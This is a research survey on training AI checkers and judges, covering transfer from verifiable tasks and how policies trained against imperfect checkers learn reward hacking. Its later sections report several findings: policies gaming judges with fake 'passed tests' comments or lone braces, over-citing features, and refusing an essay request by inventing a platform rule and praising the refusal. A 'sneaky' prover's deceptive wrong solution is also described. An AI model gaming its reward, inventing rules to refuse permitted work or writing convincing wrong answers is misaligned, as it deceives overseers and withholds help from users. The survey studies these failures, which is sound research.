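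As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the checker needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The checker analyzes each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. The improved checker then trains the next policy, and the cycle repeats. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

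For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times and revised the best ones, for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 analyses, and on the others it usually identified the real gaps. This is strong evidence that the checking works, but it is indirect because the scores also depend on how well the model writes proofs.

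*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later checker that follows a similar plan. During training, a meta-verifier compares the checker's analysis with an expert's. In use, a proof has to pass eight separate checks. If each check has a 30% chance of finding a subtle flaw, and the checks are independent, at least one of the eight will find it 94% of the time. But a 5% rate of false alarms also grows to 34%. On new proofs, the checker had an F1 score of 82.1, well above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

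Nobody has compared training on experts' scores with training on Lean's labels for the same proofs. The experts' scores have led to the more impressive results so far, but with a far larger model and much more computation.

### How far the transfer reaches

LeanPRM depends on theorems already stated in Lean, and 98% of its proofs are of theorems from two collections, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. Much of current research mathematics has no such collection. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues write in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) that formal libraries are far from complete, and that formalizing a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance.

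Their alternative uses the structure of a formal proof but keeps the proof in English. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks each module separately. This requires no training or formal tool, and on published papers with known errors it found more of the errors than asking the same model to read the whole paper. Some of what makes formal proofs easy to check is therefore available without an oracle.

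Such methods can also be too strict. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, made an AI agent justify every step of 21 research-level proofs in detail. The agent rejected all ten invalid proofs, including two that had passed an ordinary reading, but failed to approve three valid ones. In one case, it refused to assume a property that specialists take for granted. A developer who moves a checker from formal proofs to English probably has to teach it which gaps a reader would accept, and Lean provides no labels for that.

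Outside mathematics, the best evidence is a further experiment with the FoVer checkers. Kamoi and colleagues had them choose among seven answers on tasks quite unlike the training data:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, before and after training | Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 47.8% → 55.6% | 58.4% → 58.4% |
| Exam questions without mathematics | 56.8% → 54.8% | 58.0% → 60.4% |
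| Schedules, moving objects and word sorting | 74.0% → 80.0% | 69.7% → 70.7% |

The Llama checker improved greatly on two of the three kinds of task. In one scheduling problem, a witness saw Sarah at work from 11am to 2pm, but the proposed solution concluded that she must have visited an art show during those hours. Training lowered the model's score for that step from 0.94 to 0.06. The Llama checker also did better on the first and third tasks than two checkers built from the same model with sampled step labels, so practice at labeling steps does not fully explain the improvement.

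However, none of the gains for Qwen is statistically significant, and a checker based on the newer Qwen3-4B improved by only 0.7 points on average over five benchmarks. The Llama checker's clear gains were on short deductions from stated facts, much like the logic problems it trained on. It got slightly worse on the exam questions, which also require knowledge of subjects such as law and history.

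## From checkable tasks to tasks with no oracle

Kamoi and colleagues could test their checkers on law and history questions only because those exams have answer keys. Advice, essays and research plans have no answer keys, so researchers need something else to compare a checker's verdicts with before they can find out whether its skill carries over to those tasks.

### Something to compare the verdicts with

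One option is to pick a domain that has an oracle and hide the oracle from the checker. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) does this with ideas for machine-learning experiments. Researchers can test such an idea by running the experiment, but in one part of the study the policy learned only from a critic's predictions. The critic predicted 16 times whether each idea would improve the result, and the policy received a reward of 1 if the majority of predictions were positive and −1 otherwise.

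Hidden oracles give trustworthy scores, but only for tasks that have oracles, and those tasks may be easier to judge than tasks without them. A checker that can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice law question may still be bad at judging a letter of advice to a client.

Experts can label the real task instead, but they are expensive and they miss errors. Suppose 20 out of 100 answers contain an error and the experts notice 12 of them. A perfect checker flags all 20, but 8 of those flags count as false alarms when scored against the experts' labels. The more a checker outperforms the experts, the more their missed errors distort its score.

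The cheapest standard for judging a checker is a stronger model. Ding and colleagues mention a chemistry agent, ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell ChemCrow's correct results from flawed ones. Current models would surely do better, but scoring a checker by its agreement with them would still count any shared mistakes as correct.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

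The best-known attempt with expert labels is CriticGPT, an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family. It read a question and an answer containing Python code, then wrote comments, each attached to a quote from the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) made the labels more reliable by planting errors in the answers.

To make the training data, paid contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs would not be too obvious. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug.

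A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT received only the question and the altered answer. The location of the bug was privileged information in the strict sense, available only to the person who ranked the critiques.

The contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an ordinary poor answer. A description of a planted bug made them agree more. Critics trained without any planted bugs did much worse, even at finding errors that nobody had planted.

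The main test of transfer used natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time, although the human reviewers had spent a median of 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time.

Some of the skill was therefore specific to planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted ones. The natural bugs were also relatively easy, because a person had already caught each of them. The test gives little evidence about how well a checker finds errors that people overlook, where it is most needed.

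CriticGPT also reported faults that did not exist. In one published example, the task is to open a file only if it lies inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks whether the path starts with `/safedir`, so a file in `/safedir2` would pass. CriticGPT found this real security hole, but it also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, though nobody had asked for anything else.

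CriticGPT invented far more faults than human reviewers did, but fewer than ChatGPT. Critics that listed more problems found more real bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest reward-model score after adding a bonus for each comment. When a person edited CriticGPT's critiques, they stayed about as thorough but contained fewer invented faults.

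They also trained classifiers only to detect whether somebody had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. A model trained to give verdicts may therefore miss errors that a similar model can find when it writes them out.

One experiment used an oracle to score the people the critic was meant to help. Contractors received two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not help significantly. The critic was an early version and the problems were hard, but the result is a warning that people can prefer critiques that do not improve their judgment.

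### Errors in answers rated flawless

The evidence for transfer beyond code comes from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When second contractors re-rated answers rated "flawless" without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

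The critic clearly found real errors outside code, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover answers rated flawless in general. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter is 6% of the total, which is no more than a second reader would have found alone. Some reviewers may also have given a lower rating because a critique was convincing, even if it was wrong.

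It is also unclear how much the planted bugs contributed to this result. Measuring that would require running a critic trained without them on the same flawless answers, and McAleese and colleagues do not report such a comparison. The training also went beyond code, since their reward model learned from rankings of critiques and from as much general ChatGPT data as the computing budget allowed.

Later projects improved this method's training signal. Critique-RL replaced the human rankings with an answer key, DeepSeekMath-V2 added a second model to penalize invented faults, and LeanPRM collected mistakes a model made when attempting a correct answer. All three work on mathematics, so none of them repeats the test on everyday questions.

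### Kimi K2's self-updating critic

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training method for Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, that includes transfer from checkable tasks to tasks with no oracle. Reinforcement learning covered tasks with tests or answer keys and tasks without them, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. On the second kind, the model acted as its own critic.

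The model first learned to judge responses by training on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it wrote several responses to a prompt and then, as the critic, compared them two at a time using written rubrics. Some rubrics express general values, some guard against known forms of reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. The resulting ranking served as the reward.

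Meanwhile, the model worked on problems with verifiable rewards, and the developers used these attempts to keep updating the critic. They expected the updates to improve the critic's judgement of subjective tasks too, and to adjust its standards as the policy changed.

Suppose the policy starts to write longer and more confident answers, and the critic rates them highly. On mathematics problems, many of the confident answers will be wrong according to the answer key, so the critic learns to give less weight to confidence. If it also does this when ranking essays, its essay rankings improve too. But it may only learn to recheck the arithmetic, in which case its essay rankings stay the same.

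The report gives an argument for the first outcome but no measurement. Kimi K2's overall benchmark scores can't isolate the benefit, because they also reflect everything else in its training. To isolate it, researchers could start with two identical critics and stop the verifiable updates for one of them. They would then compare each critic's rankings of essays written late in training with experts' rankings of the same essays. A third critic, updated with fresh preference data instead, would show whether the oracle's verdicts help more than other new data.

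### A judge trained on mathematics

*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, measures how such training affects a judge. A small Qwen3 policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. Simple rules could not check many of the answers, so a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the oracle and labeled them correct or incorrect. A 32-billion-parameter judge then trained on about 19,000 examples to predict these labels without seeing a reference answer.

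On new answers by the same policy, training raised the judge's accuracy from 70% to 81%. A version that could see the reference answer reached 92% after training. Training therefore narrowed the gap between the two from about 16 points to about 11. The same kind of training left the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 57%. Oracle verdicts apparently help only a judge that is already capable enough to use them.

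The judge's scores then served as the only reward for training the small policy on 3,000 more mathematics problems. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the policy on mathematics contests and on physics problems:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Mathematics contests | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, untrained | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, trained | 37.8% | 15.1% |
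| 32 billion parameters, untrained | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| 32 billion parameters, trained | 43.4% | 18.8% |

The physics result, presented as generalization to another domain, shows this only for the policy, because the judge never rated a physics answer. The physics scores are also erratic. Training the large judge raised the policy's score by 2.3 points, while training the small one lowered it by 2.7.

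In a less encouraging experiment, they trained two more 32-billion-parameter judges on answers that other models had written. Both judges became more accurate on those models' answers, but neither was much use as a reward for the small policy. The benefit of the training disappeared when only the model writing the answers changed and the subject was still mathematics.

*RLLM* also reports gains in open-ended chat. This result supports using language models as judges of chat, but the experiment did not test whether training on mathematics makes them better judges of it. The judge was the 1.7-billion-parameter model with written instructions and no training as a judge.

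A more direct test would use a preference benchmark, where the mathematics-trained judge would choose between pairs of chat responses that people have already ranked. A good score would be evidence of transfer, but it wouldn't prove that the judge is useful for training. Whitehouse and colleagues tried using the public reward model that led one such benchmark, RewardBench 2, as the reward. It raised the policy's contest average only to 36.0%, less than the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge did.

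Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, ask whether practice at solving problems improves critique. They trained the same small Qwen3 model on 30 contest problems. Its reward depended on whether an answer agreed with the majority of its own answers, plus a small bonus based on how its uncertainty varied over the course of the solution. They then had it judge whether solutions in a benchmark called CriticBench were correct:

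| Training | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Majority vote only | 66.8% |
| Majority vote and random bonus | 68.0% |
| Majority vote and uncertainty bonus | 68.0% |

The uncertainty bonus beats the majority vote alone by a statistically significant 1.2 points, but a random bonus does exactly as well, so measuring uncertainty improved critique no more than noise did. Gwak and Ritter also trained models on solutions verified with an answer key, but their critique results are for the majority-vote models, which were trained without an oracle. The study is therefore only weak evidence about oracle training, although its results are consistent with LeanPRM's finding that practice at solving did not produce a better checker.

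### Checking law, biology and philosophy

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mathematics-trained checkers on other subjects. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, and kept its answer key for scoring. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question. Each solution counted as a vote for its answer, weighted in proportion to the checker's score for its weakest step. A plain majority vote would instead count every solution equally and pick the most common answer.

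Of the two checkers below, Math-Shepherd learned from sampled continuations and an answer key, as described earlier. The other learned from human labels.

| Subject | Majority vote | Gain with Math-Shepherd | Gain with Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 |
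| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 |

The stronger checker has almost no advantage outside the sciences that use mathematics. Each subject has at most 150 questions, so one question is worth about 0.7 points, and Math-Shepherd's gain in law is about two questions.

The 16 solutions left room for larger gains than the Qwen checker made. Zeng and colleagues show this by training another checker, VersaPRM, on labeled solutions from all the subjects. In their main comparison for law, VersaPRM beat the majority vote by 7.9 points, while the Qwen checker, trained on mathematics, beat it by 1.3.

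Zeng and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out where the improvement came from. VersaPRM might only have learned the format of MMLU-Pro questions, so they trained one checker on the mathematics questions alone and another on the same number of questions from random subjects. The second was better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. They also compared VersaPRM, which had started out as a mathematics checker, with a version that had no earlier training in checking. VersaPRM was better at mathematics, but the two were about equal on everything else, so the earlier mathematics training had contributed almost nothing to the other subjects.

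VersaPRM still needs an oracle, because its labels came from a 70-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer and written definitions of good and bad steps. In a manual check of solutions that this labeler had passed, Zeng and colleagues agreed with 83% of its verdicts. When they removed both the answer and the definitions, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%, which suggests that the labeler then rejected nearly everything. Because they removed both at once, it is unknown how much of the drop was due to the missing answer.

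A weighted vote measures a checker only through the answers it helps to choose. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) gives the accuracy of the verdicts themselves for a 7-billion-parameter checker of the same Qwen family. The table shows the share of flawed and correct solutions that it handled correctly, before and after further training on labels derived from formally specified planning problems:

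| Subject | Flawed solutions | Correct solutions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.5% → 48.9% | 71.1% → 65.8% | 58.3% → 57.4% |
| Physics | 24.4% → 25.3% | 71.8% → 63.6% | 48.1% → 44.5% |
| Biology | 13.2% → 18.4% | 86.1% → 75.7% | 49.7% → 47.1% |

The original checker was much worse at rejecting flawed solutions in biology than in mathematics, although it accepted correct biology solutions more often. It probably let through most errors it had no way of recognizing.

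The planning labels made the checker stricter in all three subjects. In biology, where the original checker was very lenient, this raised the paper's summary figure, an F1 score, from 22.8 to 29.6. The increase looks like transfer from formal planning to biology, but the average in the last column falls. FoVer and LeanPRM produced similar false alarms after training on formal labels.

### How far a policy's skill spreads

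*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence on whether policies transfer. The team trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 5,000 prompts each and varied only the prompts and the reward. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model trained on human preferences, which scored the whole response without a reference.

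They measured conversational quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each response with a competitor's, with a correction for length. The win rates were:

| Training prompts | Reward from a verifier | Reward from a preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Chat | – | 61.2% |

The base model scored 4.3%. Training it on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the improvement that chat training did, and 71% on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. Some of this improvement probably occurred because a base model has had little practice at answering requests, and any reinforcement learning teaches it to give a complete answer.

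Training on more verifiable questions did not close the remaining gap. General-Reasoner, which started from the same base model and trained on 46 times as many, scored 30.3%. There was almost no gap in the other direction. The policy trained on chat solved 79.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 79.8% for the policy trained on mathematics with a verifier.

AlpacaEval uses a model's judgment as the standard, so its scores depend on which model is the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced the usual judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained policy's win rate fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the two verifier-trained policies scored 8.9% and 11.4%. The policies' ranking stayed the same, so it is more reliable than any of the percentages.

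These results bear on checkers only indirectly. The verifier rewarded only the final answer, so nothing in training pushed the policy toward a friendly tone or a helpful layout. The policy might still be able to pick the better of two responses. Checking this would require testing the verifier-trained policies as judges of chat responses.

The study shows that a final-answer reward and a human preference are different targets, so training a checker to predict the reward does not directly train it to predict the preference.

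### The case for and against transfer

One reason to expect skill at finding errors to carry over is that many errors have the same form in every subject. For example, a plan for a clinical trial might say on page two that a computer will assign patients to treatments at random, and on page nine that doctors will choose the treatment. A checker that has learned to compare each step of a proof with the earlier ones could catch this contradiction without knowing any medicine. The FoVer checker did something similar when it found the conflict in Sarah's schedule. CriticGPT found errors in answers unrelated to code, which also suggests that the skill carries over.

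The opposing view is that such errors are a small part of what makes open-ended work good or bad. A checker needs medical and statistical knowledge to judge whether 200 patients are enough to reveal a rare side effect. The choice of whether the trial should measure survival or quality of life is partly a question of values, which a checker can't learn to answer from any amount of practice with unit tests. The results for law, biology and philosophy support this view, as does the gap on AlpacaEval.

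In an online discussion of the question, Pfau takes a position in between, guessing that training on a nearby checkable task takes 3 to 10 times as many examples as training on the target task itself. For example, the checkable task might be solving olympiad problems, and the target task comparing the clarity of two proofs.

In the policy experiments, Yin and colleagues reached a win rate of 34.8% with 1,000 chat prompts and a preference model, and 35.1% with 5,000 verifiable questions from many subjects. Matching the chat prompts therefore took roughly five times as many verifiable questions, which is within Pfau's range. But this factor cannot be constant, because General-Reasoner used far more verifiable questions without scoring higher, while more chat prompts kept raising the score. Pfau also expects diminishing returns.

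Most of the checkers in these tests have 7 or 8 billion parameters and little knowledge of law or biology. A larger model may already have the knowledge and only need training to use it for checking. That would fit the *RLLM* result, where training helped the large judge but not the small one. But FoVer's small effect on the newer Qwen3-4B suggests that a model that already checks well has less to gain from training.

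Present evidence supports assuming only partial transfer. Checks for contradictions and unsupported steps seem to carry over, but judgements that depend on subject knowledge or taste mostly do not.

### Leaving the ground truth with the grader

A checker used to train a policy may not have to work without ground truth. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give the judge the ground truth throughout training and withhold it only from the policy.

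They started with about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A language model turned passages from them into questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, answers the question from memory. The judge, which does not change during training, sees the answer, the passage and the rubric, and awards points for each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points:

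```
r  =  (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_M) / W
```

Here s_j is the number of points awarded for criterion j, from 0 to its weight w_j, and W is the sum of the weights. Suppose a question asks why an alloy cracks when welded. The rubric gives 4 points for the mechanism, 3 for the temperature range, 2 for an important exception and 1 for correct terminology. An answer that gets everything right except the temperature range earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. A pass-or-fail reward would give it 0, the same as an answer that gets everything wrong.

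Splitting the score also reduces the effect of the judge's random errors. If its errors on the criteria are independent and equally large relative to each criterion's weight, the variance of the total is the variance of a single criterion's score multiplied by the sum of (w_j/W)². For the alloy question, that sum is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.3. Bhattarai and colleagues note that shared errors do not cancel this way. If the judge misreads the passage, it may get every criterion wrong.

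The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available points on new questions. It also did better than the original Llama model on two mathematics benchmarks and two versions of a science benchmark, none of which came from the documents. Since one model wrote the rubrics and another awarded the points, the 71.7% partly measures how well the policy learned to meet those models' standards. The outside benchmarks are better evidence that it learned something more general.

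Keeping the ground truth makes the judge more accurate, as it did in *RLLM*. But like any student of a privileged teacher, the policy cannot work out the temperature range if it appears only in the hidden passage. A criterion's score can't fall below 0, so a made-up range scores no lower than an omitted one, unless another criterion penalizes unsupported claims. Training could therefore encourage confident guesses.

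Rubric-grounded training also leaves the user without a checker, because the judge depends on the passage and the user does not have one. Training itself requires a document that contains the answer, so the method does not extend to designing a new clinical trial. There, the developer would again have to rely on a judge that can read only the proposal.

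## What happens when a policy is trained against the checker

A judge that can read only the proposal will sometimes approve a bad one. A low error rate may be good enough if a developer uses the judge only to grade finished work. But if the developer trains a policy on the judge's scores, bad proposals that the judge approves can come to dominate the policy's output, because training reinforces whatever the judge approves.

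### How training multiplies a rare mistake

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct and 900 are wrong. The checker accepts 80 of the correct programs. It rejects the 890 wrong programs that have ordinary errors, but accepts the other 10, which each have a comment claiming that the code passed every test. The checker has accepted 1.1% of the wrong programs, and its balanced accuracy is 89%, which is high for a learned checker.

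Suppose the policy writes N programs for one task, each with a 1% chance of containing the comment. If the checker gives programs with the comment its highest scores, best-of-N selection picks one whenever at least one of the N programs contains it. That happens 15% of the time with 16 programs and 98% of the time with 400.

Training does more damage because it changes what the policy writes. In the simplest version, the developer keeps the accepted programs, trains the policy to write the same mix, and repeats:

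| Rounds of training | Programs the checker accepts | Programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 82% | 89% |
| 5 | 85% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 52% |
| 20 | 98% | 10% |

The first round works very well because it removes the ordinary mistakes. After that, programs with the comment make up a larger share each round, because the checker accepts all of them but only 80% of the correct ones. The acceptance rate, which is all the developer can see without tests, keeps rising.

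### Which mistakes a policy finds

Training can reward an output only if the policy already writes it at least occasionally. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) based a prediction on this. They studied judges that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some of these judges still accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as correct.

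For each of 14 such patterns, they measured how often the policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The product, multiplied by the 256 answers in each training step, is the pattern's exposure:

```
exposure  =  256 · (share of answers with the pattern) · (judge's acceptance rate)
```

If 1% of the answers are a lone brace and the judge accepts a brace on 63% of problems, it rewards about 1.6 such answers per step.

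The policy learned to exploit at least one pattern in 12 of the main training runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in only six of those runs. Overall accuracy was also a poor guide. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. But on hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

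All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same problem. On a hard problem, the brace may be the only answer the judge accepts, so the update pushes strongly towards it. On an easy problem, the judge accepts several honest answers, so the update towards each one is weaker.

These runs don't show how common the problem is in practice. The policy wrote such patterns by itself only 19 times in about 175,000 answers, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them. Without this fine-tuning, the policy exploited nothing in 300 training steps.

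### Why the training record does not reveal it

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that training logs alone, however detailed, are not enough to detect that a checker is accepting wrong outputs. Training depends on what the checker accepts, not on what is correct. Suppose the same checker is used in two worlds, one where everything it accepts is correct and one where some of it is wrong. The logs have the same distribution in both worlds, so an alarm based on them goes off equally often in both.

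The theorem covers only the information that training itself produces. A person who reads a few answers and finds only braces has learned something that is not in the rewards. The theorem still applies fully to errors that a reader would not recognize.

In one language-model experiment, the model must replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tests only the last two digits. Each prompt contains a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so copying the hint earns the reward. The model had first been trained on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After further training against the checker, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

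In a simpler simulation, how correctness changed over time depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell from the beginning. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell. When 10% were wrong, it kept rising for as long as the simulation ran. A developer who sees early improvement therefore can't conclude that it will last.

### Judges that reason before they score

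A better judge helps for a while. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. The weak judge agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, and the strong judge agreed with it 92% of the time. With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply but the panel's score improved much less, and the policy peaked at step 200. With the strong judge, the policy was still improving at the last checkpoint.

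The outcome also depends on more than the judge's accuracy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the March 2026 study that treats gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, compared judges that reason in writing with judges that give a score immediately. The gold judge first rated responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of these ratings to train Qwen3 models as judges. Each judge then supplied the only reward for training small policies on new requests, and the gold judge scored the resulting policies.

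The reasoning judges learned to copy the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. A short stage of reinforcement learning followed, which mainly fixed badly formatted output. As a control, two other judges also reasoned in writing but learned by reinforcement learning from the scores alone. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's view of the trained policies |
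|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor by the end |
| The same, given the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Poor by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Poor by the end |
| 4 billion, copied the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very good |
| 8 billion, copied the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very good |

A judge's agreement score on the fixed test tells us almost nothing about whether training against it will lead to reward hacking. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest did not, at least as measured by the gold judge. Policies trained against judges without reasoning typically ended with top scores from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a penalty for moving away from the original policy did not prevent it.

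Judges that reasoned longer before scoring also worked better. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens led to worse reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and neither worked as well as one that wrote nearly 1,000.

The good scores in the last two rows came from another form of reward hacking. The policies improved slowly for hundreds of steps, then their scores rose sharply, so the researchers read the outputs. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that the platform's rules forbid essays. It then wrote a line marking the end of the response, added a note praising the refusal, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

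The gold judge kept giving such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1 also overrated them. As the judge for the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where it compares two responses, it preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That ranked the policy above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5.

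So the study shows that reasoning judges train policies that the gold judge scores highly, but not that users would find those policies better. One likely explanation is that the small judges picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by copying its reasoning, so a trick that worked on a small judge also worked on the gold judge. Judges trained only on the gold judge's scores may have learned less of its way of judging, so their policies found tricks that only their own judge accepted.

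Like the judges that learned from scores alone, a checker trained on unit tests has no reasoning to copy, because a test suite produces only verdicts and error messages.

### Measuring the damage with an exact oracle

The gold judge can be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. In this task, models explain why access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features determined each decision.

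The true score (F1) combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that mattered, and recall is the share of the features in a sufficient reason that the explanation cites. In one example, three features decided the case and the model cited eight, including those three. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its F1 is about 0.55.

The researchers then built imperfect checkers and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each one, while the exact program scored every answer in the background. The "sufficiency" checker, a common choice in research on explanations, asks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. Citing eight features when three are enough gets full marks from it. The true scores on new access rules, which started at 0.731, ended as follows (two figures mean two runs):

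| Checker used for training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact program | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency of the cited features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Allow-or-block decision only | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Out-of-date copy of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model reads off the cited features | 0.865 |

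The policy gamed both the sufficiency and recall checkers by citing more and more features. The first sufficiency run ended with a score of 0.940 from its own checker and 0.667 from the exact program. The checker that scored only the decision failed because nearly every answer got the decision right. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all the answers in each group therefore got the same reward, and the model learned nothing.

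The out-of-date rules did no visible harm, although they give the wrong decision on some requests. They scored explanations too low but ranked them nearly correctly, and this kind of training depends almost entirely on the ranking. The language model did well for a similar reason, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest. That result also comes from a single run.

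Arunkumar and colleagues recommend auditing a checker before training against it, by measuring how often it ranks the worse of two explanations higher and whether it tends to score too high or too low. Checkers that scored too high did more damage for the same amount of misranking. This pattern held when they repeated the experiment with other software and another model, but the size of the damage changed. The damage from the sufficiency checker was 0.218 points in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repetitions.

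The over-citation carried over to a new domain. When the model trained against the sufficiency checker had to explain decisions by real, publicly available access rules that it had never seen, it still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of only 0.702. Yet it had the highest overall F1 of all the models, at 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained with the exact program. Over-citation lowered F1 only slightly on the real rules, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the damaged model. The differences in F1 are within the margin of error, but even equal scores would have hidden the damage.

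### Games between provers and a checker

If a policy is going to find the checker's mistakes anyway, a developer can use that search. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one large model to play two roles, depending on its instructions. The "helpful" prover was trained to write correct solutions to school-level word problems that would convince a much smaller checker, and the "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that would convince it.

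One sneaky solution is to a problem about two people who split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. A gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each person pays $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person pays $75.

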